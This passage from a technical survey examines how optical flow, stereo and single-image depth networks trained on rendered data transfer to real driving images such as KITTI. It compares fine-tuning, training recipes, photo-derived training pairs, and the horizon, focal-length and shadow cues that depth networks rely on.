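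Points without a match are a problem for newer networks too. Hsieh and Yu sorted the errors of one version of WAFT by type of pixel. On KITTI, hidden or out-of-frame pixels are 13.9% of the total but contribute 52.3% of the summed error. Their average error is 13.63 pixels, compared with 1.72 in the interior of visible surfaces. FATE cuts the average error on these unmatched pixels to 11.05 and is level with WAFT on the rest. It groups pixels that probably belong to the same moving surface, so it can use the visible part of a car to estimate the motion of the part that has left the frame.

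SEA-RAFT, a simplified version of RAFT, has a much higher error than the original on Sintel final (4.11 against 2.71) but a much lower one on KITTI (12.9% against 17.4%). Its training data also included TartanAir, whose scene structures Chanda and Kumar describe as closely aligned with KITTI's. In *FAST*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Sun Yat-sen University, credit SEA-RAFT with showing that training on static scenes, where only the camera moves, improves generalisation. Most of a KITTI image is also a static scene filmed by a moving camera. But SEA-RAFT also differs from RAFT in its design and loss, so this comparison can't show how much TartanAir contributed.

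SEA-RAFT does worse than RAFT on Sintel final mostly because of fast motion. Where the true motion is below 10 pixels, SEA-RAFT's EPE is 0.55 and RAFT's is 0.51. Above 40 pixels, the figures are 26.9 and 17.6. SEA-RAFT beats RAFT on Sintel clean, which renders the same film without the blur and fog, so the ranking of the two networks can change without any real images.

The ranking of the 2026 networks also reverses between Sintel and KITTI. FlowIt (S) has a lower EPE on Sintel clean than any earlier network in the table, but its Fl-all on KITTI only equals that of RAFT, which is six years older. The largest version of FlowIt has a 14% lower EPE than the smallest on Sintel clean and a 35% lower Fl-all on KITTI, so most of the benefit of the larger size does not show up on Sintel. The ranking also depends on the score used, since FlowIt (XL) has a lower EPE on KITTI than WAFT (Twins) but more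 wrong pixels.

Longer input can also help on one benchmark and hurt on the other. When Zhang and colleagues gave MegaFlow four frames instead of two, its EPE on Sintel final fell from 2.07 to 1.83, the best zero-shot result there. On KITTI the EPE rose from 3.00 to 3.20, and to 3.67 with six frames. They attribute this to objects leaving the view quickly as the car drives forward. *FlowIt* argues that extra frames are especially useful to fine-tuned networks on KITTI because the car's own motion dominates the images, and the multi-frame networks do lead its fine-tuned table. Both findings may be right, since a network trained on driving footage can learn how a road moves over several frames, which it can't learn from FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D.

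Some of KITTI's difficulty comes from the size and shape of its images and has little to do with their being real. KITTI images are more than three times as wide as they are high, unlike the training crops. Huang and colleagues found their network sensitive to image size, so they cut each KITTI image into overlapping tiles, estimated the flow in each, and blended the results. Zhang and colleagues also attribute much of MegaFlow's weaker score after fine-tuning to KITTI's resolution and shape.

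KITTI is also a narrow sample of real video. Reijalt and colleagues tested many C+T checkpoints on 8,204 other real image pairs. Networks that beat RAFT on the standard benchmarks often did no better than RAFT on these pairs, and sometimes did worse.

### What fine-tuning on KITTI does

Without training on KITTI, RAFT gets 17.4% of the pixels wrong in KITTI's 200 public scenes. After fine-tuning on those scenes, it gets 1.5% wrong in them and 5.10% wrong in the hidden ones. The 1.5% mostly measures how well RAFT has memorised its training examples. FlowFormer's last training stage alone, with 50,000 steps of six examples each, uses each KITTI pair about 1,500 times.

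The second column below is therefore the right comparison for the zero-shot score. The two columns cover different but similar scenes. The hidden-scene figures come from *FlowIt* and, for PWC-Net, from Zhang and colleagues' *MegaFlow*.

| Network | Zero-shot, public scenes | Fine-tuned, hidden scenes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWC-Net | 33.7% | 9.60% | 72% |
| RAFT | 17.4% | 5.10% | 71% |
| FlowFormer | 14.7% | 4.68% | 68% |
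| SEA-RAFT (L) | 12.9% | 4.30% | 67% |
| DPFlow | 11.1% | 3.56% | 68% |
| WAFT (DINOv3) | 12.9% | 3.56% | 72% |
| WAFT (Twins) | 9.9% | 3.53% | 64% |
| FlowIt (S) | 17.3% | 4.50% | 74% |
| FlowIt (XL) | 11.2% | 3.59% | 68% |

Fine-tuning removes between 64% and 74% of the wrong pixels for every network. Networks from 2025 and 2026 need it as much as PWC-Net did. Fine-tuning also helps more than six years of better design. A fine-tuned RAFT gets 5.10% of pixels wrong, far fewer than any zero-shot network in the table.

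Methods with nearly equal scores on the KITTI leaderboard can differ widely in how well they transfer. WAFT (Twins) and WAFT (DINOv3) share a design but use different pretrained image networks. Their KITTI scores are 3 percentage points apart zero-shot and 0.03 points apart after fine-tuning, so the leaderboard ranking would not help someone choose between them for roads outside Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded.

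The improvement can't be credited to the 200 KITTI pairs alone, because the mixed stage also includes Sintel and the real driving images of HD1K. MegaFlow's final stage was the mixed one, with no further training on KITTI alone, and its error on the hidden scenes still fell to 3.94%. None of these comparisons separates the effect of KITTI's images from that of HD1K's.

The best fine-tuned error rates continue to fall slowly. *Learning Optical Flow with Task-Oriented Feature Adaptation* (2026) adds a module to WAFT and reaches 3.22% from two frames, and several multi-frame networks are below 3%. Between fine-tuned FlowNet2 and fine-tuned FlowIt (XL), the share of wrong pixels fell by 69% on the background, from 10.75% to 3.29%, but by only 42% on moving vehicles, from 8.75% to 5.09%.

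Fine-tuning can also produce reversals. S-Flow, a 2021 network, narrowly beats FlowFormer on KITTI's hidden scenes (4.64% against 4.68%) but is clearly worse on Sintel's (1.50 against 1.16 on the clean version). Huang and colleagues suggest that S-Flow's method, which averages candidate positions much as GMFlow does, suits KITTI's rigid cars and buildings better than Sintel's bending bodies. That can't be the full explanation, because GMFlow does poorly on KITTI.

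### Stereo networks

Stereo networks follow the same steps with a smaller table, because they compare each position only with those in the same row of the other image. DispNetC (2016) was the first network to compute disparity directly from two images. Successors such as GC-Net and PSMNet processed the table more heavily, over a range of disparities that the designer fixed in advance. RAFT-Stereo (2021) removed that limit by adapting RAFT's repeated look-ups.

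The standard training set for stereo networks is Scene Flow, which has 35,454 training pairs and consists of FlyingThings3D and two smaller rendered sets, Driving and Monkaa. Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi (2024), in *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties*, call poor generalisation from synthetic to real images one of the field's most critical problems, which surveys of the first networks had already raised.

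*BridgeDepth* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained only on Scene Flow. The score is D1, which applies KITTI's 3-pixel-and-5% rule to disparity. The last column gives the error on KITTI 2015's hidden scenes after fine-tuning, where the paper reports it.

| Network | Year | KITTI 2012, zero-shot | KITTI 2015, zero-shot | KITTI 2015, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSMNet | 2020 | 6.2% | 6.5% | |
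| RAFT-Stereo | 2021 | 4.7% | 5.5% | 1.82% |
| IGEV-Stereo | 2023 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 1.59% |
| NMRF | 2024 | 4.2% | 5.1% | 1.59% |
| IGEV++ | 2024 | 5.1% | 5.9% | 1.43% |
| FoundationStereo | 2025 | 3.2% | 4.9% | |
| BridgeDepth | 2025 | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.40% |

Zero-shot errors are lower for stereo than for flow, as expected, since stereo matching is an easier problem. Fine-tuning removes a similar share of the errors, from 67% for RAFT-Stereo to 76% for IGEV++. Before fine-tuning, IGEV++ has higher errors than RAFT-Stereo on both KITTI editions, but after fine-tuning its errors are a fifth lower.

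FoundationStereo and BridgeDepth rank in opposite order on the two KITTI editions, although the same car recorded both in the same region. This reversal doesn't support a strong conclusion.

The same network's score can vary by 0.4 points from one paper to another, so a gap of that size between networks may be noise. *STEREOFLOW* (2026) lists RAFT-Stereo at 4.3% on KITTI 2012 and 5.7% on KITTI 2015, while Guan and colleagues' table lists it at 4.7% and 5.5%.

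BridgeDepth combines stereo matching with Depth Anything V2, a single-image depth network already trained on real photographs. It cuts the zero-shot error of NMRF, the stereo network it builds on, by 43% on Middlebury's indoor scenes and 66% on ETH3D, a mixed indoor and outdoor set, but by only 12% on KITTI 2015. *BridgeDepth* also lists a lower KITTI 2015 error, 4.2%, for the network's single-image output, but Guan and colleagues first aligned that output to the lidar depths.

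Newer methods also improve less on KITTI than on rendered images. From RAFT-Stereo to BridgeDepth, the average disparity error on Scene Flow's rendered test images fell by 34%, from 0.56 to 0.37 pixels, while the KITTI 2015 error fell by 18%.

In 2026, the lowest zero-shot errors have come with much more rendered data. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) trained a fast network on about 1.4 million synthetic pairs, about 40 times as many as in Scene Flow, and reached a zero-shot error of 3.49% on KITTI 2015. Its six data sources include Virtual KITTI 2, which imitates KITTI's streets, so this is an easier test of transfer than training on Scene Flow alone. *WAFT-Stereo* (2026), also trained only on synthetic pairs, had a zero-shot error on KITTI 2015 at least 10% lower than earlier leaders. After 3,000 more training steps on KITTI's public scenes, it also ranked first on the hidden scenes.

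Fine-tuning still makes the larger difference. TRUST-Stereo reached 3.49% with 1.4 million rendered pairs, two and a half times the 1.40% that BridgeDepth reached with Scene Flow and the few hundred public pairs of the two KITTI editions.

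## What makes rendered training data transfer, from 2016

A flow network trained only on rendered images makes about two thirds fewer errors on KITTI after further training on real driving pairs. Researchers have suggested that rendered pairs lack the look of real images, the size and type of real motions, the layout of a road and the faults of a real camera. Some of the gap may also come from poor training recipes.

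Mayer and colleagues tested most of these suggestions by making variants of FlyingChairs that differed in one property and training a new network on each. For flow they used a smaller version of FlowNetC, trained for 600,000 steps with four image pairs per step. They measured each network's EPE on Sintel clean and, in some experiments, on KITTI 2015. For camera faults they used DispNet, a stereo network, because errors in disparity maps are easier to judge by eye.

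They began with a comparison of existing rendered sets. The Sintel column covers 133 pairs that they had held back from training.

| Training set | Sintel clean, EPE | KITTI 2015, EPE |
|---|---|---|
| FlyingChairs | 5.73 | 16.23 |
| Sintel | 6.42 | 18.13 |
| FlyingThings3D | 6.64 | 18.31 |
| Monkaa (animated film) | 8.47 | 16.17 |
| Driving (crude street scenes) | 10.95 | 11.09 |

FlyingThings3D has real 3D motion and more realistic lighting than FlyingChairs, but the network trained on it did worse on both tests. The network trained on Driving did best on KITTI and worst on Sintel.

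### Lighting and texture

To test lighting, Mayer and colleagues rebuilt the flying chairs in 3D and rendered them in several ways. The network's EPE on Sintel was 4.41 with no shading and 4.16 with fixed, even shading. It was 4.22 with a lamp that cast moving shadows and highlights, and 4.24 with a mixture of the two kinds of shading. Some shading helped, probably because it gives plain surfaces detail to match, but the most realistic lighting did not help further.

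Mayer and colleagues concluded that "realism is overrated". The lighting experiment is weak evidence that this holds for real roads, because its only outside test was on Sintel, a rendered film. Mayer and colleagues also suspected that chairs alone offer too few kinds of material for a network to learn how highlights behave.

Texture mattered more. Training with photographs from Flickr on the shapes and backgrounds gave an EPE of 4.57 on Sintel, compared with 5.08 for computer-generated cloud patterns and 5.85 for patches of flat colour.

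*Optical Flow Dataset Synthesis from Unpaired Images* (Wälchli and Favaro, 2021) came closer to testing whether networks need real textures in training to do well on real images. Wälchli and Favaro cut pieces out of a picture, shifted and bent the pieces and the background at random, and recorded the resulting flow. They made one training set from frames of the animated film *Sintel* and another from KITTI's own frames, using the same random motions for both. RAFT got 17.05% of KITTI's pixels wrong when trained on the film's textures and 16.03% wrong when trained on KITTI's, so switching to KITTI's textures removed only 6% of the errors. Training on KITTI's textures also worked for Sintel clean, with an EPE of 2.14, compared with 1.93 for the film's own textures.

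This experiment is the clearest evidence that the look of the images explains only a small part of the gap. But its random motions were nothing like driving, so it doesn't show whether appearance would matter more if the motions were realistic.

### Size and type of motion

FlyingChairs has roughly the same spread of motion sizes as Sintel. Mayer and colleagues made versions of it with all motions doubled or tripled, and trained a network on each version. EPE on Sintel rose from 4.60 with the original motions to 4.99 with doubled motions and 5.75 with tripled motions. They concluded that training motions should match those in the test set, and called this disappointing, since a network should ideally cope with any motion.

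Their other results fit this rule less well. On test pairs with doubled motions, the network trained on the original motions had an EPE of 11.25, slightly lower than the 11.68 of the network trained on doubled motions. FlyingThings3D contains plenty of motions between 40 and 160 pixels, but the network trained on it was worse in that range than the one trained on FlyingChairs, and better only above 160 pixels. Motion size therefore can't be the only reason the network trained on FlyingThings3D did worse.

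This experiment did not include KITTI either. *The Devil in the Details* (Kwon, Kim and Oh, 2023) did, using RAFT and 20,000 image pairs made by pasting cut-out objects onto photographs. The only thing that varied was how often the objects made motions of each size. RAFT got 48.20% of KITTI's pixels wrong when all sizes up to 150 pixels were equally common, 43.46% with the distribution that FlyingChairs uses, and 41.86% with one that falls off faster, as motion in natural video tends to.

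The type of motion made a larger difference. Both teams started with objects that only shift, then added rotation, then scaling, which makes an object grow or shrink between frames. The table gives the EPE.

| Motions in the training pairs | Mayer and colleagues, Sintel clean | Mayer and colleagues, KITTI 2015 | Kwon and colleagues, Sintel clean | Kwon and colleagues, KITTI 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
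| Shifts | 4.86 | 17.90 | 2.55 | 10.31 |
| Shifts and rotation | 4.79 | 18.07 | 2.33 | 12.09 |
| Shifts, rotation and scaling | 4.52 | 15.48 | 1.98 | 7.17 |

In both studies, rotation helped slightly on Sintel and hurt on KITTI, while scaling helped on both benchmarks, more so on KITTI. In the second study, scaling cut Fl-all on KITTI from 38.82% to 29.24%.

Driving explains why. If a car moves forward by $\Delta$ between frames, an object at distance $Z$ grows in the image by a factor of

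$$\frac{Z}{Z-\Delta}.$$

At 2.8 m per frame, the highest speed in KITTI 2012, a parked car 20 m ahead looks 16% larger in the next frame. A network trained only on shifts has never had to match a patch with an enlarged copy of itself. Because two teams changed only this property, in different networks, and got the same pattern, it is the best-isolated cause in the literature.

Scaling alone still leaves the error far above the 17.4% that RAFT reaches after training on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D. Flat cut-outs also can't reproduce how near objects move past far ones when a camera moves through a scene with depth.

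### The layout of a road

In a typical KITTI image, the sky is at the top, the road at the bottom, and walls and parked cars at the sides. The car's own forward motion produces most of the flow. Mayer and colleagues made the Driving set to imitate this, with blocks and cylinders for buildings and ready-made models of cars, trees and street lamps. They matched the focal length, the distance between the cameras, the lighting and the materials to KITTI's, but left out road signs and pedestrians.

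The network trained on Driving, a crude rendered street, had a 32% lower EPE on KITTI than the network trained on FlyingChairs, and almost double that network's EPE on Sintel. A network can evidently learn patterns, such as a flat surface at the bottom of the image, that reduce its error on road scenes and increase it elsewhere. But Driving differs from FlyingChairs in layout, motion and camera, so the result doesn't show which of these differences helped.

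Virtual KITTI copies real driving footage far more closely. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) rebuilt real KITTI videos as virtual scenes and rendered them with exact ground truth, including flow and depth. They concluded that the gap between the real and virtual worlds is small. But their evidence came from tracking, the task of following each vehicle through a video, and the networks in that comparison were trained on real images and then run on virtual ones. The problem for flow is transfer in the opposite direction, from rendered training images to real ones.

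The tracking test was also lenient. *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020), a re-rendering of the same five scenes with a newer game engine, describes the procedure. For each real video and its copy, the researchers searched for the tracker settings that gave the highest combined score on both. They then reported that some settings gave high and similar scores on the two videos. That is weaker than showing that settings chosen on one video work on the other.

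*Flow-Anything* (Liang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested this for flow by comparing networks trained on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D with the same networks after further training on Virtual KITTI 2. The further training lowered Fl-all on KITTI 2015 from 17.4% to 7.90% for RAFT and from 23.4% to 10.7% for GMFlow.

Every image in that extra training was rendered. Fine-tuning on real pairs takes RAFT to 5.10% on KITTI's hidden scenes, so the rendered copy closes about three quarters of the distance. The use of rendered images can therefore explain only a modest part of the gap on KITTI. It is harder to tell which of the copy's features helped, since it reproduces KITTI's street layout, forward motion, wide image shape and, to some extent, its look. Because it copies KITTI's own roads, the result is weak evidence of how the networks would do in another city.

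### Camera faults

Rendered images are cleaner than photographs. A camera sensor usually records only one colour at each pixel, through a repeating pattern of filters called a Bayer pattern, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which can leave coloured fringes along edges. Mayer and colleagues simulated this process on FlyingThings3D and fine-tuned DispNet on the altered images. Its score on KITTI 2015 was 5% better than after the same training on clean images.

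This experiment changed only the pixel-level faults, so it isolates their effect. The measured benefit of 5% may be too low, because the two networks' outputs differed mostly along object outlines, where KITTI's lidar ground truth has gaps. Even so, it is small compared with the benefit of fine-tuning on KITTI itself, which removes 67% to 76% of a stereo network's errors.

They also added blur and over-strong colours to imitate a stereo camera with cheap wide-angle lenses. The network trained on the degraded images produced visibly finer detail on that camera's pictures, especially towards the edges, where the lens blur was strongest. They had no ground truth for those pictures, so they could only judge the improvement by eye. They ran both experiments on stereo and only presumed that the findings would carry over to optical flow.

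### The order of training and the recipe

Mayer and colleagues also tested whether the order of the training sets matters. Every network had a long training phase, then a shorter one with smaller adjustments. The figures are EPEs on Sintel clean.

| Long phase | Shorter phase | Sintel clean, EPE |
|---|---|---|
| FlyingChairs | FlyingThings3D | 4.05 |
| FlyingChairs | FlyingChairs | 4.15 |
| Both, mixed | Both, mixed | 4.25 |
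| FlyingThings3D | FlyingChairs | 4.60 |
| FlyingThings3D | FlyingThings3D | 4.93 |

On Sintel, training on the simple FlyingChairs images first and more complex 3D scenes second beat mixing the two by 5% and beat the reverse order by 12%. It beat continuing with FlyingChairs alone by only 2%. The researchers suggested that the chairs teach the general idea of finding matching points before 3D scenes introduce confusing expectations.

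On KITTI, the second training stage reduces error far more. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, RAFT's error fell from 37.56% after FlyingChairs to 17.44% after FlyingThings3D. When they replaced FlyingChairs with their own pasted dataset, the error was 29.24% after the first stage but 16.72% after FlyingThings3D. Most of the gain from a better first dataset can disappear by the end of the training schedule.

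*AutoFlow* (Sun, Vlasic and colleagues, 2021) uses an automated search to choose the training set instead of designing it by hand. A program pastes randomly shaped pieces of video frames over a background, moves and bends them, and can add motion blur and fog. Adjustable settings control the shapes, motions and effects. The search trains several copies of RAFT on data from different settings, scores each copy on a target dataset, and samples new settings near the ones that scored best. Eight rounds of eight networks took about seven days on 48 graphics processors.

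The search optimized for Sintel final, so it used Sintel's ground truth but none of KITTI's. Compared with training on FlyingChairs and then FlyingThings3D, RAFT's EPE fell by 8% on Sintel final, from 2.80 to 2.57, and by 29% on KITTI, from 5.92 to 4.23, but rose on Sintel clean from 1.68 to 1.95. PWC-Net improved even more on KITTI, from 9.81 to 5.76, although the settings had not been tuned for it.

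The search produced motions that didn't resemble Sintel's and included too few small ones, which conflicts with the advice to match the test set's motion sizes. Sun and colleagues suggest that small motions add little to an average error in pixels, so training on them does little to lower the average that the search minimises. If so, the best training data depends on the error measure as well as on the test images.

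In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Architecture and Training for Optical Flow*, Sun, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) showed that part of AutoFlow's improvement came from longer training. They retrained three existing networks, changing the training recipe step by step. The new recipe included gradient clipping, which limits how far a single training step can change the network, and a one-cycle schedule, which raises the step size early in training and then lowers it. The table gives Fl-all on KITTI 2015 before fine-tuning, and each row adds to the recipe in the row above.

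| Change | IRR-PWC | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| FlyingChairs, older recipe | 44.06% | 32.52% |
| AutoFlow data | 26.95% | 19.92% |
| Gradient clipping | 18.31% | 17.95% |
| One-cycle schedule | 17.87% | 15.32% |
| Much longer training | 15.20% | 13.41% |

The new data gave the largest single improvement for both networks, though the measured gain from each change depends partly on the order in which the team made them. For IRR-PWC, a relative of PWC-Net, gradient clipping alone removed almost a third of the remaining errors, so a poor training recipe can look like a failure to transfer.

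With the full recipe, the KITTI error of the third network, PWC-Net (2018), fell from 42.81% to 16.29%, below the 17.4% of RAFT's original C+T checkpoint. RAFT's lead over PWC-Net shrank from about 10 percentage points to 3.

The same held after fine-tuning. On KITTI's hidden scenes, retraining cut PWC-Net's error from 9.60% of pixels to 5.54%, and RAFT's from 5.10% to 4.31%. Much of the apparent progress in network design between 2018 and 2020 came from better training. RAFT's zero-shot error in the previous section, about half PWC-Net's, therefore reflects differences in both design and training.

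### Training pairs made from photographs

Another way round the shortage of real flow is to start from a real photograph and invent the motion. Aleotti, Poggi and Mattoccia (2021), in *Learning optical flow from still images*, call their version "depthstillation". A single-image depth network estimates how far away each pixel is, and the program uses these depths to place the pixels in 3D space. It then moves a virtual camera by a random amount and computes where each pixel lands in the new view:

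$$p_1 \sim K\, T\, D(p_0)\, K^{-1} p_0.$$

Here $p_0$ is the pixel's old position, $D(p_0)$ its estimated depth, $T$ the camera's movement and $K$ a matrix that holds the focal length and image centre. The flow is the difference between $p_1$ and $p_0$. The second image is the photograph with its pixels moved to their new positions.

The flow is exact for the invented scene even when the estimated depth is wrong, because the program builds the second image from the same depths. The second image has flaws, though, because the new view exposes areas that the photograph never showed, and the program has to fill them with plausible content.

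Depth makes the motion realistic. With the focal length that Aleotti and colleagues assumed for a 640-pixel-wide image, a sideways camera movement of 0.2 units shifts a point at depth 5 by about 15 pixels and a point at depth 50 by about 1.5 pixels. If the program gives every pixel the same depth, both points shift equally, as they would on a flat surface facing the camera.

One study trained RAFT on 20,000 image pairs made from everyday photographs in the COCO collection and compared it with RAFT trained on rendered sets using the same hardware.

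| Training data for RAFT | Sintel clean, EPE | KITTI 2015, Fl-all |
|---|---|---|
| FlyingChairs, then FlyingThings3D | 1.64 | 18.71% |
| Photographs, same depth everywhere | 5.50 | 35.52% |
| Photographs, estimated depth | 2.52 | 16.26% |
| Photographs, estimated depth, holes filled | 2.63 | 12.42% |
| As above, with separately moving objects | 2.35 | 11.98% |
| FlyingChairs, FlyingThings3D, then photographs | 1.88 | 13.08% |

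Training on the COCO photographs cut RAFT's error on KITTI by a third (from 18.71% to 12.42%) but made it 60% worse on Sintel clean. Aleotti and colleagues attribute this to the type of image, since FlyingThings3D and Sintel are both computer graphics, while COCO and KITTI are both photographs.

Their table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The pairs with constant depth also came from real photographs, but training on them gave an error on KITTI almost twice that of training on the rendered sets. Adding estimated depth more than halved it. RAFT trained on pairs made from about 4,000 of KITTI's own frames had an error of 13.35%, no better than with COCO's pictures of people and pets. As in Wälchli and Favaro's texture swap, using images of the target roads did little by itself.

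Kwon and colleagues found more evidence against explaining transfer by image type. On two more driving sets, they compared the COCO-trained RAFT with RAFT trained on their own flat cut-outs. The COCO version was better on Virtual KITTI, which is rendered (an EPE of 3.92 against 6.38), and worse on HD1K, which is real (1.44 against 1.06). COCO's virtual camera motions share features with KITTI that carry over to a rendered copy of KITTI but not to every real road.

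The advantage of training on photographs also disappeared after fine-tuning on real driving data. Aleotti and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 160 of KITTI's public pairs and tested them on the other 40. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on photographs had an error rate of 16.72%, compared with 25.53% for the version trained on rendered sets. After fine-tuning, the rates were 9.15% and 8.09%, respectively. Training on rendered sets and then photographs gave the lowest error rate, 7.93%.

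Flow-Anything refines the same idea and applies it at a larger scale. It splits each photograph into 64 layers at different depths, uses a newer depth network, moves objects separately from the background, and fills the holes with an image generator. In the simplest comparison, Liang and colleagues trained RAFT from scratch on 20,000 pairs made from COCO and got an Fl-all of 11.95% on KITTI 2015, against 17.44% for the C+T checkpoint. Using six times as many photographs lowered Fl-all only to 11.16%.

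Their best result came from training SEA-RAFT on much more data, first FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D and then image pairs made from a large mixture of photo collections. Without any KITTI labels, it had an error of 5.27% on KITTI's public scenes, compared with 14.2% after training on the two rendered sets alone and 6.72% after Virtual KITTI 2. On KITTI's hidden scenes, the network trained on the mixture had an error of 4.91%, slightly lower than the original RAFT's after fine-tuning on KITTI's labels.

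Several things changed together to produce the 5.27%. Liang and colleagues left the dataset under test out of the mixture, but about 200,000 of the remaining photographs were taken from cars, in BDD100K, nuScenes and Cityscapes. For nuScenes and Cityscapes, they also set the virtual camera by hand to move like a car, going forward and turning by no more than 2 degrees, whereas depthstillation moved it in any direction and turned it by up to 10 degrees. Their list of sources for the mixture also includes labelled rendered datasets, such as Virtual KITTI 2. The result is strong evidence that a network can do without KITTI's labels, but it only weakly indicates which ingredient replaced them.

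This time, results on Sintel improved too. After training on the mixture, SEA-RAFT had an EPE of 1.06 on the clean version and 2.22 on the final one, compared with 1.19 and 4.11 after training on TartanAir and the usual rendered sets. But the old trade-off returned when Liang and colleagues used a single source of photographs. After training on pairs made from COCO, RAFT had an error of 10.32% on KITTI and an EPE of 1.81 on Sintel clean, up from 1.43 before it trained on any photographs. With pairs made from KITTI's own images, the figures were 7.13% and 2.10. The variety of the mixture may avoid the trade-off, but they didn't test that separately.

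### Unlabelled video from the target road

Real video is plentiful even where ground truth isn't, and a network can learn from it without labels. One method shifts the second image back by the estimated flow and adjusts the network until the result resembles the first image. Aleotti and colleagues tested UFlow, which learns this way. It got 25.52% of KITTI's pixels wrong after training on DAVIS, a collection of varied real videos, but only 10.00% wrong after training on about 4,000 unlabelled KITTI frames. Footage from the same kind of road therefore helped far more than real footage of other subjects.

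Lin, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combine unlabelled video with rendered data in *SciFlow*. They make two copies of a network trained on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D, a teacher and a student. The teacher estimates the flow for an ordinary pair of images. The student gets the same pair with a real image partly blended into the second frame, and training pushes the student's estimate towards the teacher's wherever the teacher's seems reliable. They update the teacher slowly, as a running average of the student's recent versions.

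Training with unlabelled KITTI video cut RAFT's Fl-all on KITTI 2015 from 17.4% to 8.4% and its EPE from 5.04 to 2.27. It cut the Fl-all of MobileFlow, which needs about a tenth of the computation, from 22.6% to 8.95%. Blending, the new part of the method, accounted for only a small part of these gains. RAFT's Fl-all was 10.1% with the slowly changing teacher, 9.7% after adding the reliability check, and 8.4% after adding blending. Without the slow averaging, training diverged.

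Most of the improvement came before Lin and colleagues switched the blending on, so the KITTI frames presumably also served as training pairs, with real driving motions. Their description has real images entering only through the blending, which would mean the improvement came from appearance alone. The experiment therefore doesn't separate learning KITTI's appearance from learning its motions. It does show that unlabelled footage from the target roads can remove about half the errors, roughly what Virtual KITTI 2 achieved for the same network with rendered copies.

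They also adapted MobileFlow with 1.5 million frames of varied stereo video from the web and report an Fl-all of 6.24% on KITTI. That version had first trained on 200 labelled KITTI samples. KITTI 2015 has exactly 200 public pairs, so the score probably covers scenes whose ground truth the network had trained on.

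## Depth from a single image: transfer from synthetic scenes and between driving datasets, since 2016

A single-image depth network has no second view to match, so it depends on patterns learned from its training images, and some of those patterns hold only for the camera that took those images. When a network trained on images from one car is tested on images from another, its error can be six or more times as large, even when all the images are real.

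### Focal length and scale

An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears $h = fH/Z$ pixels high, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The distance is therefore

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}.$$

With KITTI's focal length of about 700 pixels, a car 1.5 m high and 30 m away is 35 pixels high in the image, and so is a 15 cm model of it 3 m away. A network that recognises a full-size car can infer its real height $H$, but it still needs the focal length $f$. If a network trained on KITTI receives images from a camera with a focal length of 1,050 pixels, the same car at 30 m is 52.5 pixels high, and the formula with KITTI's focal length puts it at 20 m. Everything else also comes out a third too near. With a focal length of 467 pixels, the estimate is 45 m, which is the more dangerous mistake.

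In the first case every predicted depth is too small by a factor of 1.5, so AbsRel is 0.33 and $\delta_1$ is 0%. The usual alignment multiplies every prediction by 1.5, which changes the scores to 0 and 100%, so the aligned scores don't reflect any of the error.

*Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by rendering one indoor scene through several cameras. Two cameras with different fields of view and positions produced similar images even though the depths differed, while cameras in the same position produced very different images of the same depths.

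Newer networks account for focal length explicitly. Metric3D converts every training image to one standard focal length and multiplies its output by the ratio of the real focal length to the standard one. UniDepth and Depth Pro estimate the camera's properties from the image, so they also work when the focal length is unknown, but that estimate can be wrong. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) tested UniDepth and Metric3D on the side and rear cameras of DDAD, a long-range driving dataset. UniDepth estimated the camera properties poorly and had an AbsRel between 0.56 and 0.72, while Metric3D, which uses the known focal lengths, stayed between 0.11 and 0.15.

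### Distance from height in the picture

A road offers another cue. If the ground is flat and the camera is $Y$ metres above it, an object that touches the ground at image row $y$ is at distance

$$Z = \frac{fY}{y - y_h},$$

where $y_h$ is the row of the horizon and rows count downwards. This formula works for any object, whatever its size, but it needs the camera's height and tilt.

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four published networks on edited KITTI images to find out which cue the networks use. They cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images at simulated distances of one to three times the original. In one set, the car shrank and moved up towards the horizon, as a real car does when it drives away. In another, it moved up but kept its size, and in the last, it shrank but its wheels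 stayed on the same row of pixels.

When a car's size and position in the image changed together, three networks followed its distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still followed the distance roughly, with larger errors. When only the size changed, their estimates stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size. Some of the networks had learned from stereo pairs and others from video, which suggests that their reliance on position rather than size doesn't depend on one training method.

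The shortcut works on KITTI because the camera's height and tilt relative to the road hardly change. Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether the networks correct for changes in tilt. For one network, MonoDepth, they compared the true horizon in KITTI images with the horizon implied by the estimated depths. The implied horizon moved only 0.6 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved. They then imitated a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees by cropping images at different heights. All four networks underestimated the shift, and their estimated distances to obstacles changed although nothing in the scene had moved.

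A tilt of 0.8 degrees moves the horizon by about 10 pixels. If a network corrects for only six of them, it misplaces the horizon by four pixels. A car 50 m away touches the road only 23 pixels below the horizon, so the formula then gives a distance of about 43 m or 60 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. At 10 m the same mistake changes the estimate by less than half a metre.

Camera height has a similar effect. Koledić and colleagues estimated that KITTI's camera is 1.66 m above the road and that the camera in Waymo, another driving dataset, is 2.15 m above it. With the same focal length and horizon, a car 30 m from Waymo's camera would appear at the same vertical position in the image as a car 23 m from KITTI's.

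The shortcut also affects which objects a network detects. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, and MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place. When they added a black shadow under each object, the network detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. Almost every car in KITTI has a shadow beneath it, so the network had apparently learned to use shadows to detect objects.

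Van Dijk and de Croon could not tell whether the uniform training images or the design of the networks caused this behaviour. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats their tests on DPT, a newer network design. DPT relies less than MonoDepth on the point where an object meets the ground, and it also uses the object's size. It handles tilt better and detects the fridge without a shadow. But DPT had also trained on a much larger mixture of datasets, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from that of the training images.

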